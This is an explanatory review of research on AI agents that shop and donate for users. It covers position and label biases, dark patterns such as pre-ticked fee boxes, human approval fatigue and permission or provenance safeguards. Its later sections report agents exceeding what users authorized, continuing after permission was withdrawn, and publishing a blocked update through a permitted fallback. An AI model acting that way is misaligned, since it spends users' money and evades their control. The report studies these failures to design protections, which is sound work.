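Labels also changed what the agents bought. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The models were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers, but when one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time.

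The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. When the search returned three identical businesses, their order in the list hardly affected the choices of the most capable models. These included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both shown position effects in the mock shop. The much shorter list may explain the difference.

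The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favored the first offer. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time.

An agent that accepts the first offer does the customer no harm if the others are equally good, but it will miss a better one. Longer lists of search results didn't help. In one restaurant market, customers' total benefit, measured as the value of what they got minus the price, fell when their agents saw 100 results instead of three. It fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

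Charities don't usually send competing offers to a donor's agent. The closest equivalent is probably an agent that pays the first suitable campaign it finds before looking at any others.

### What newer models do

The most recent of these experiments covers models released up to July 2026. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces for products and services ranging from groceries to short-term lodging. Each request had exactly one right answer, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements.

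The researchers ran every task in two versions, with the same products and prices and no false information in either. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, biased rankings and preselected add-ons, to favor randomly chosen products that were never the right answer.

Across five models, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time on the neutral pages and 17.3% of the time on the pages that used all eight techniques at once. The best of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stress test, and it doesn't show how often agents fail on real sites.

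They also tested each technique alone in their general retail shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score without any of them. Sponsored slots cut the score to 63%, biased ranking to 75%, prices that went up later in the purchase to 83%, and preselected add-ons to 90%. These figures measure whether the agent bought the right product, so they don't show how often it left an unwanted add-on in the order.

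In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label put agents off when the product stayed in the same place. A sponsored slot also moves the product up the page, which could explain why sponsored slots still did harm. In another CAVEAT test, moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 runs. Before the move, agents had opened its page in 45 of 60 runs without buying it, so they weren't simply overlooking it.

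With all eight techniques switched on in the retail shop, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from low to high increased its rate of correct choices from 52% to 90%. GPT-5 never chose correctly on low reasoning. But in a catalog expanded to 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol on high reasoning chose correctly 90% of the time on neutral pages and in none of 50 runs with the techniques. In each of those 50 runs, it bought something from the first of 88 pages of results.

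The wording of a request can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues asked for a product with two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, without saying which mattered more. In 86 of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that was best on the first quality named, out of those it had looked at. A donor who asks for a charity that is "local and well run" may not realize that the order of her words could affect the choice.

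### Boxes the page has already ticked

Two studies tested agents on dark patterns, page designs that lead people into choices they didn't intend. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to add such designs, including a preselected subscription for $99.99 a year, to 55 live websites. They tested five agents and 29 people, and most of the people believed the designs belonged to the websites.

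*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, with 200 human participants. Its "sneaking" category includes preselected add-ons, items the site puts in the cart, and fees that appear late.

The table shows how often these designs worked. Some models ran in different agent software in the two studies, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

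| Who did the task | Left a preselected option in place (Guo and colleagues) | Fell for sneaking (Cuvin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 55% |
| o3 | Not tested | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% or 81%, depending on the software | 86% |

In SusBench, people did only somewhat better than most of the agents. The differences weren't statistically significant, and each agent encountered only about 30 preselected options. People had a much clearer advantage in DECEPTICON, whose designs on generated sites, taken together, worked on people 31% of the time and on the agents 60–79% of the time.

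In SusBench, OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation, and the researchers had another model answer yes to its requests for permission. A real user, such as a donor, might have noticed the extra charge at that point.

DECEPTICON also contains the closest thing to a donation test. Cuvin and colleagues describe an agent that failed to notice or remove an unrequested donation in its shopping cart. But in the standard prompt, they told most of their agents not to interact with "useless web elements like Login, Sign-in, donation". An agent that followed this literally would have left the donation in the cart, so the example is weak evidence of how agents treat donations.

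DECEPTICON also found that better models were more vulnerable to dark patterns, while CAVEAT found the opposite. In DECEPTICON, dark patterns worked on the smallest Qwen model 39% of the time and on the largest 74%, and more reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable. The findings may differ partly because weak agents often get stuck before a trick can work. The smallest Qwen model neither completed the task nor fell for the trick in about half its attempts. CAVEAT used newer models and counted only correct purchases as successes, so agents got no credit for getting stuck. Its results are the better guide to current models, but they don't show how often those models untick a box.

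### Applying the results to a gift

These findings matter most when an agent fills in an ordinary donation form in a browser. Fundraise Up's in-chat route avoids some of the problem because its instructions require the agent to ask about the fee, and it keeps marketing consent off.

The order of campaigns probably matters if the donor names only a cause. Fundraise Up's instruction files are text lists of up to 25 campaigns, and Allouah and colleagues found position effects in text lists too. If the donor names a specific campaign, its position should matter much less, because the newest models in the mock shop almost never failed when they had to buy a particular brand.

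Suggested amounts shouldn't have much effect on an agent told to give exactly $50. But if the donor asks for "a small gift", the agent might choose the first amount listed or one labeled "most popular". None of these experiments measured how agents choose an amount, so these predictions are more speculative than the point about campaigns.

A preselected monthly option on a donation page resembles the $99.99 subscription. If a user writes "Give $50" without saying how often, an agent that leaves "monthly" selected could turn a gift she meant to make once into a recurring one. Adding the word "once" should help, because the preset would then contradict her instruction.

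The option to cover processing fees is the closest match to a preselected add-on, since it is usually a box ticked by default that slightly raises the charge. If agents treated it as they treated the preselected options in SusBench, they would leave it ticked 63–87% of the time. Newer models may leave it ticked less often. A donor could also give the agent a reason to look at the box by saying that the total charge must not exceed $50.

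A platform tip may be harder to remove if the donor must open a menu, choose "other" and enter zero. In DECEPTICON, designs that added extra steps worked on agents in 86–100% of attempts and on people in 44%.

Agents can also get marketing consent wrong if the form uses a double negative. On confusingly worded questions in SusBench, agents chose the unwanted option about half to two-thirds of the time, compared with 53% for people. One agent in DECEPTICON worked out that "oppose not allowing" meant "allow", but still answered yes to sharing the user's data.

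### Telling a page effect from a model's preference

Suppose an agent picks the malaria charity over the children's hospital in 90 of 100 runs. The model may prefer the malaria charity, or the page may have listed it first. To find out, a researcher can keep the same two charities and descriptions and run the test 100 times in each order. Here are three invented agents that look identical until the order changes:

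| Agent | Picks malaria charity when it is first | Picks malaria charity when it is second | Average | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |

Agent A chooses by position on the page and has no preference between the charities. Agent B prefers the malaria charity wherever it appears. Agent C is influenced by both position and charity. Each charity is listed first in half the runs, so an agent's average choices across the two orders show its preference between the charities. The difference between its choices in the two orders shows the effect of position.

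With 100 runs in each order, Agent C's 30-point gain has a margin of error of about 11 points. Detecting a five-point gain could take more than a thousand runs in each order.

A researcher could run the opposite test by keeping the layout and descriptions fixed and swapping only the two charities' names. If the model picks the same name after the swap, it is responding to the name. Li and colleagues gave their products invented names so that agents couldn't rely on what they knew about real brands. A donation test would need real names as well as invented ones, because the researcher also wants to measure the model's opinion of each charity.

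Allouah and colleagues shuffled the positions of real products, so their results reflect both the product and its position. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. Position can't easily explain that gap, since the watch moved around the page for all three models.

To test whether a pre-ticked fee box affects an agent, a researcher can run the same donation with the box ticked at the start and again with it unticked, changing nothing else. If the agent leaves the box as it found it, the page's default determines the final setting. If the box always ends up ticked or always ends up unticked, regardless of how it started, the setting comes from the model. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses similar pairs to test misleading charts, changing the chart while keeping the task, the available actions and the scoring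 the same.

A live donation page could spoil such a test. Fundraise Up's software can tick the fee box for some donors and not others, so two runs on the same page might start with different presets. To account for this, researchers could test on a saved copy of the page or record the presets at the start of every run.

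## What people notice and approve

An agent that leaves a fee box ticked does no harm if the donor notices before she approves the payment. Most current donation systems rely on her to notice. There seem to be no published tests in which real donors check gifts drafted by an agent, so the evidence comes from donation pages that people filled in themselves and from experiments in which people supervised agents doing other kinds of work.

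### Preset amounts and tips

*Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment on an online fundraising platform. The experiment varied the prefilled gift amount and the prefilled extra contribution to the platform itself. Whichever gift amount was prefilled became the most common gift among people who gave.

Total donations didn't change, because the preset amount led some people to give more and others to give less. Suppose a page presets $50, and two visitors who would have given $30 and $70 on a blank form both leave the amount at $50. The charity receives $100 either way, so the effect doesn't appear in its accounts, even though one donor gave $20 more than she would have chosen and the other gave $20 less.

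By contrast, higher presets raised contributions to the platform overall. This is probably because people arrive at a donation page with some idea of what they want to give but have rarely thought about tipping the website, so few had a higher figure in mind. If so, donors are least able to check the fields they have never considered, such as the 16.5% tip that GoFundMe preset on its charity pages.

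People may also be more likely to accept a value that is already in a draft than the same value offered as a suggestion. In a laboratory experiment, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. Their willingness to follow the default also depended on how closely their interests matched those of whoever had set it, and on how well informed they were themselves. The experiment didn't involve AI agents, but accepting a default seems most reasonable for a donor who assumes that her assistant is on her side and knows little about children's charities herself. She might therefore be less likely to object if the assistant writes the malaria charity into a draft than if it asks, "How about this one?"

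### Boxes that made political gifts recurring

In the months before the 2020 US election, several political campaigns added a pre-ticked box to their donation pages. Unless the donor unticked it, a single gift became a weekly one. Ma and Woods (2023), reporters for the economics program *The Indicator*, interviewed a Florida entrepreneur who remembered making a few thousand dollars in one-off contributions. He hadn't seen the box, and his credit card company then alerted him that the campaigns wanted to charge him around $20,000 more.

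Some pages were more misleading than others. EFF's *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021) describes two pre-ticked boxes on the National Republican Congressional Committee's page, which used the same WinRed donation flow as the Trump campaign. The Democrats' congressional committee, which used ActBlue, preselected a monthly gift but presented it in a larger space and much clearer language. EFF thought that someone who meant to give once would still have to look carefully on that page.

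*Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) measured how the weekly boxes affected donations. Campaigns added the boxes at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in donations at campaigns that had just added one with the change over the same period at campaigns that hadn't. This comparison removes much of the general rise in giving before an election from the estimate. The data covered 14.8 million donations by 2.6 million donors through WinRed and ActBlue, according to a Columbia Business School article about the study, also titled *Dark Defaults*.

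*Dark defaults* estimates that the boxes increased donations by more than $43 million and refund requests by almost $3 million. The boxes affected only weekly recurring gifts. If the pages had made people more eager to support a candidate, other kinds of donations would probably have risen too, so the paper suggests that many donors may not have intended to give weekly. Campaigns also raised more this way the longer they kept the boxes up.

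These figures imply about 7 cents in refund requests for every extra dollar. Some donors who didn't request a refund presumably wanted to give every week, but others may never have noticed the charges or may have decided that a refund wasn't worth the effort, so the lack of a request doesn't show that a donor was content. A platform that counts complaints about gifts made by agents would have the same problem, because donors can only complain about payments they have noticed.

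The political donors at least had the box in front of them, which a donor who sees only an agent's confirmation prompt may not.

### Watching an agent fill in the page

Supervising an agent can still protect people from bad presets. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed eight web tasks by themselves and supervised an agent on eight others. They didn't know that the study was about the manipulative designs on the websites. In the supervised tasks, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could let it run to signal approval or skip it to signal disagreement.

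| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful preselected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage represents only about eleven attempts, so the smaller differences mean little. The large gain on preselected settings is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people had become better at spotting presets. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative after 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of those they did alone. They often avoided a trap because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Some of the gain may also be due to the agent, Operator, which the researchers had picked for its high avoidance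 rate in an earlier test.

Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. But several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the alternatives on the same page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

A donor whose agent shows her one charity may check only whether it is acceptable, without comparing it with one she would have preferred. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a paper on attackers who use people's own agents to deceive them, describes a similar change of mindset, in which people who delegate a task ask "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?"

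### Mistakes that look reasonable

A donor could read a prompt carefully and still miss an assumption behind it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology company to use a browser agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

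The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, and residency affects the price. Two people noticed the assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A donation agent can make the same kind of mistake about where the donor lives.

In a follow-up with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, the researchers showed participants finished results and asked whether they were correct. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong results when the display was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked sensible. An agent making a donation might report that it searched for children's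 charities, compared their ratings and picked the best one, which is a sensible process but could still lead to a charity the donor wouldn't have chosen.

The team then built a display based on these findings and tested it on another twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. This shows that a clearer display can create false confidence, but the groups were too small to show that it usually does.

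More checks don't necessarily help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people reviewed code written by an agent. They ran tests and inspected the output but never did the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. A donor could likewise reread "American Cancer Society of Michigan, $50" several times without checking the registration number, which would show that the charity is a lookalike.

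### How often people refuse a bad request

Some experiments plant a bad request among ordinary ones and count how many people approve it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues did this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Each volunteer made twelve decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which sounds harmless but contains the raw invoices.

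Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a sentence explaining what the action would do.

| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
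|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts was small enough to be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be bad, and people who seldom see a bad one may check less carefully.

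A typical donation prompt resembles the simplest of the four. "Donate $50 to this charity?" accurately describes the payment but omits that the donor asked for a monthly gift and that the agent had rejected a local hospital.

### Small extras that people approve

The study closest to the case of a donation with add-ons is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went further. Two of the seven cost money: $12 for travel insurance and $25 for an airport lounge pass.

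One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The table shows how many people approved the unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

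| Unrequested action | Prompt for every action | AI reviewer decides when to ask | User's own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Surprisingly, people who had written their own rules approved the most. This could be partly because anyone firmly opposed to a type of action chose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. That can't explain much of the result for spending, because 31 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for money. Even if the other four had all refused the insurance, the approval rate would have been 54%. But Yan added people to this group later, so the recruitment wasn't fully random. The group also blocked fewer unrequested actions than the others in the original random sample.

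Participants who approved the insurance did not necessarily overlook anything. The prompt stated the price, and some may have thought $12 of insurance was a good idea, particularly as no real money was involved. Similarly, a donor who sees an $8.25 tip and accepts it has made a choice, even if the idea came from the page. The answers participants gave beforehand are stronger evidence of a problem. In 24 of the 56 cases where people with "ask" rules had said the assistant should never do something, they later approved it.

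An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Participants chose this attractive compromise between "allow" and "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that, in actual use, users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so the rise may not reflect a change in behavior.

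*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. A 97% approval rate could be a sign of this, but it isn't proof. The rate depends on how many of the requests deserve approval:

approval rate = (1 − b) × g + b × m

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, g is the share of good requests that people approve, and m is the share of bad requests that they approve. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfectly attentive user approves all the good ones and none of the bad ones, so her approval rate is 97%. Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random has the same approval rate but stops only about 3% of the bad ones. If only one request in a thousand is bad, the attentive user approves 99.9% of all requests.

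Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. That suggests users don't approve everything automatically, though plans may need changing more often than commands do.

To measure how closely people pay attention to requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

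This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

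A donor who approves one gift a month is unlikely to get tired of donation prompts alone. But if her assistant also asks before sending each email or buying groceries, the donation prompt may be the fiftieth prompt she has seen that week, and it will need to look different from the others for her to treat it differently.

### How many unwanted gifts get through

The number of unwanted gifts depends on how often agents make mistakes as well as on how often donors catch them. Suppose that 4% of drafts contain a choice the donor doesn't want, and that donors catch half of these. Both numbers are invented. Out of 100 drafts, 4 contain an unwanted choice, donors stop 2 of them, and 2 gifts go wrong:

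100 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.5) = 2

If donors approve 98% of drafts, a platform can't tell from that figure alone whether the other 2% were the ones with mistakes.

With the same invented 4%, the catch rates from the experiments would lead to these results:

| Catch rate | Unwanted gifts per 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| 13.6%, as with Anthropic's testers | 3.5 |
| 45%, as with the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study | 2.2 |
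| 75.8%, as with their best prompt | 1.0 |

None of these rates comes from donations, and they could be too high or too low for a donor checking her own gift. She knows what she wants better than a volunteer knows what a fictional user wants. But the wrong choice of malaria charity, if it still fits her instructions, is much harder to recognize as a mistake than a dangerous command.

More careful checking also leads people to refuse more legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of them with the short description and about 14% with the best prompt. If both differences carried over to donations, switching to the best prompt would stop about one more unwanted gift in every 100 drafts and hold up five or six more wanted ones. That might still be worthwhile, since the donor can correct a draft and try again, but a charity might disagree if some donors gave up.

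One approval of a monthly gift covers many payments. If 1,000 donors each approved a draft for $50 a month, 20 of the gifts would be unwanted at the invented rates. If nobody cancelled those 20 gifts for a year, they would cost the donors $12,000.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want to keep control of what agents spend, but the results don't always show what kind of control they want. GoCardless, which sells recurring bank payments, reports that 64% of UK consumers are open to AI managing their recurring payments if they keep limits or final approval. Only final approval would show a donor each choice of charity, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people would accept limits alone. Support for an AI that manages household bills also may not extend to one that picks charities.

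In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permission requests. However, most of Anthropic's testers failed to stop an obviously dangerous command. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the people and settings were different, but they are a good reason not to use survey answers to measure what people notice.

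In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people correct an agent's mistakes in two ways, only at the end of a task and at several points along the way. After trying both, 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced the average time by 13.5%, since a mistake found early leaves less work to redo. An agent making a donation could similarly ask about the charity before it fills in the form. In the researchers' earlier interviews, however, one person said that if they had to check everything, it would be easier to do the task without the agent.

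Several of the people who supervised Operator for Tang and colleagues were happy for an agent to fill in their personal details, but they didn't want it to spend money or choose among several reasonable options on its own. One asked for the top three choices before confirming anything.

People can feel in control when they are not. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control whichever arrangement they used. This included those who wrote their own rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

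## Permission and audit designs, and what tests of them show

A donor can feel in control and still approve things she never wanted, so a better confirmation prompt solves only part of the problem. Designers can also change what the agent asks before it prepares the donation, what the payment system accepts, and what is checked afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these designs on agents that write code, do office tasks or use online services, but none of those tests involved a donation.

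| Design | Failure it addresses | Cost to the donor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about important open fields first | The agent picks the cause or charity for her | One or two questions | Indirect, from agents on other tasks |
| Show where each value came from | A guess or page preset passes for her own choice | A longer prompt | Software checks tested; labels untested on donors |
| Offer several charities under a stated rule | She sees only one option | Time to compare them | Proposed |
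| Settle ties with an outside random draw | A "random" pick follows the model's preference | Accepting the result | Tested on leisure activities |
| Pay only charities on her own list | Money goes to a charity she never considered | Making and updating the list | Similar fixed rules tried in a simulation |
| Enforce limits outside the model | The agent exceeds or outlives her permission | Some wanted payments fail | Tested on software and online services |
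| Itemized receipt | Extras go unnoticed | Reading it | Proposed |
| Cancellation window | She spots a mistake just after approving | A delay | Some platforms hold funds; untested for agents |
| Periodic renewal | An unwanted gift runs for years | Answering a reminder | Proposed |
| Audit over many runs | The bias is too small to see in one donor's gifts | None directly | Researchers use the method on models |

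### Asking before choosing

In the usual design, the agent picks a charity and then asks the donor to confirm it. In a question-before-choice design, the agent asks the donor to clarify her request before it looks for a charity. If she asked for "something that helps children's health", the agent would ask whether she means hospital care near her or disease prevention abroad.

The agent should ask the user about an open form field if a different answer would change who gets the money, how much the user pays or for how long. It should also ask about fields that only the user can answer, such as a tax declaration. A fixed rule can handle the rest, for example by leaving marketing consent off.

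The best evidence for asking early comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users had authorized and turned them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. They ran four models in three kinds of agent software, at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs. Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't.

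The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to recognize. Unlike real people, the simulated user also had fixed wishes and refused every proposal that went too far. An experiment that forced agents to ask in a random half of the runs would be more convincing.

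Leaving the decision to ask to the model also gives uneven results. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Separate software can force the question instead. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a tool called ProvenanceGuard that intercepts an agent's action before it runs and checks three things:

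- whether the action suits the task;
- whether its details can be traced to the user's words or to earlier results;
- whether the request leaves more than one reasonable action open.

A language model does much of the checking. Its input for the last check excludes the agent's proposal, so the model can't simply generate a justification for it.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard on recordings of agents that had acted wrongly. In 148 of these, the user's request was usually missing necessary information. ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of those bad recordings, while a language model simply told to judge the actions missed 44.3%, averaged over 11 models. ProvenanceGuard did less well on 62 recordings of office tasks, missing 18.7% compared with the language model's 32.4%. It also interrupted fewer of the office tasks that had gone well (13.0% compared with 31.2%).

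The tool should block a payment to the malaria charity, because the donor's request fits a payment to the children's hospital equally well. Her request also fits payments to hundreds of other charities, on any day of the month, so someone still has to decide which of these differences are important enough to ask her about.

### Showing where each value came from

A source record labels each field of a gift with where its value came from, such as "you said this", "the assistant assumed this" or "the page had this ticked". The donor can then look first at the values she didn't supply.

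The model that filled in the field shouldn't write the label, since it could describe its own guess as her wish. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure that leaves most of the work to ordinary matching:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered or a trusted constant, the software gives it that label.
2. If it exactly matches something a tool returned, such as a field on a web page, the label names that tool.
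3. If it is clearly a reworking of known values, it gets their combined label.
4. If the source is unclear and the value gives the agent authority to do something, the software treats it as untrusted.
5. In other unclear cases, a language model classifies the value, and the software uses the cautious label if the model isn't confident.

The donor's "$50" would pass the first step. A ticked fee box would be labeled as coming from the page. The choice of charity would probably be untrusted, which is a good reason for the agent to ask her about it.

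These labels have to distinguish values that came from the donor from values that came from the page. ProvenanceGuard accepts earlier tool results as support for a value, so a fee box that the agent had read from the page could pass its tracing check even though the donor never mentioned fees. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a paper on checking the values agents submit, separates values visible in the conversation from defaults in a tool's specification, which is a more useful distinction here.

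Nobody seems to have tested whether source labels help donors catch mistakes. In the closest study, of Magentic-UI, people recognized more wrong answers when the display listed the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed too. Labels also don't explain a choice. A donor who sees "Chosen by the assistant" knows which line to question but not why the assistant prefers that charity.

### Shortlists, draws and lists of payees

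People who supervised a shopping agent sometimes looked only at the product it had selected. A donor could compare charities if the agent showed three side by side, but the agent could still choose three that favor its own view of the cause.

In one design, which is still only a proposal, the agent chooses charities by a stated rule, making its choices easier to check if other people can apply the rule and get the same result. "The three best children's charities" would not meet that condition, but "three charities drawn at random from the children's hospitals on the IRS list within 100 miles" would, though it ignores quality. A rule could add a minimum rating from a named evaluator, and the donor would then rely on the evaluator's judgment instead of the model's.

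If the user likes two charities equally, the software can choose one at random. When models picked weekend activities, a coin flip removed their bias, but a clock reading that they could interpret afterwards didn't. The software must therefore save the two names and the rule, such as "heads means the hospital", before it draws. It should draw once, outside the model, and keep the result, since an agent that could repeat the draw could continue until it got the charity it was biased towards. A random draw doesn't remove bias in how the two charities were shortlisted.

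A list of permitted payees prevents payments to anyone else. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already supports such lists, but they guard against the model's bias toward certain charities only if the donor chooses the names herself. She also has to update the list whenever she wants to give to a new disaster appeal.

Yan's simulated day illustrates the advantage of deciding in advance. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they applied to, as expected, because the software enforced them automatically. When an "ask" rule applied, participants usually approved the action. But getting people to commit in advance is difficult, and participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. A payee list may be easier to accept, since a donor names the charities she likes and the rest are ruled out without her having to think about them.

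### Limits that the model can't override

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software. The tasks came from known failures, and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the average isn't an estimate for everyday use. The tests do show what can happen when an agent's only restriction is the wording of the request.

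These results suggest that better models may not solve the problem. More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the material (23.5% against 17.6%). An agent that resists prompt injection could therefore still go beyond what a well-meaning donor asked for.

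Developers' security notices describe a related weakness in the software around the model. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 such notices from three agent products, all for flaws since fixed. In 12, the user's approval didn't cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script.

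GoCardless keeps the amount and the payment form outside the model for this reason, and AP2 requires ordinary code to check a mandate's limits. Santos-Grueiro adds that the system must check for a valid approval at the moment it makes a change, because the approval may have ended since the agent last checked.

He tested this with coding agents that prepared a software update and then lost permission to publish it. A system that checked only whether the files were unchanged published all twelve updates. The protected system published none of them, and its extra check added less than a thousandth of a second on average.

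A donor who cancels after her agent has prepared a payment needs the same protection. Telling the agent about the cancellation helps, but doesn't reliably stop the payment. In a related test of five models, prompt notice of a change stopped nearly all unauthorized actions by three models and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead with the unauthorized actions, even when they could have looked up the change.

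If a donor has approved several charities, blocking payments to one may not stop the agent from spending the money. After the protected system blocked the update, the agents in eleven of the twelve cases published it to a test site, which their instructions permitted as a fallback. Similarly, an agent that could no longer pay the hospital might pay the next charity on the donor's list. A "stop" button should make clear whether it cancels payments to one charity or the agent's whole budget.

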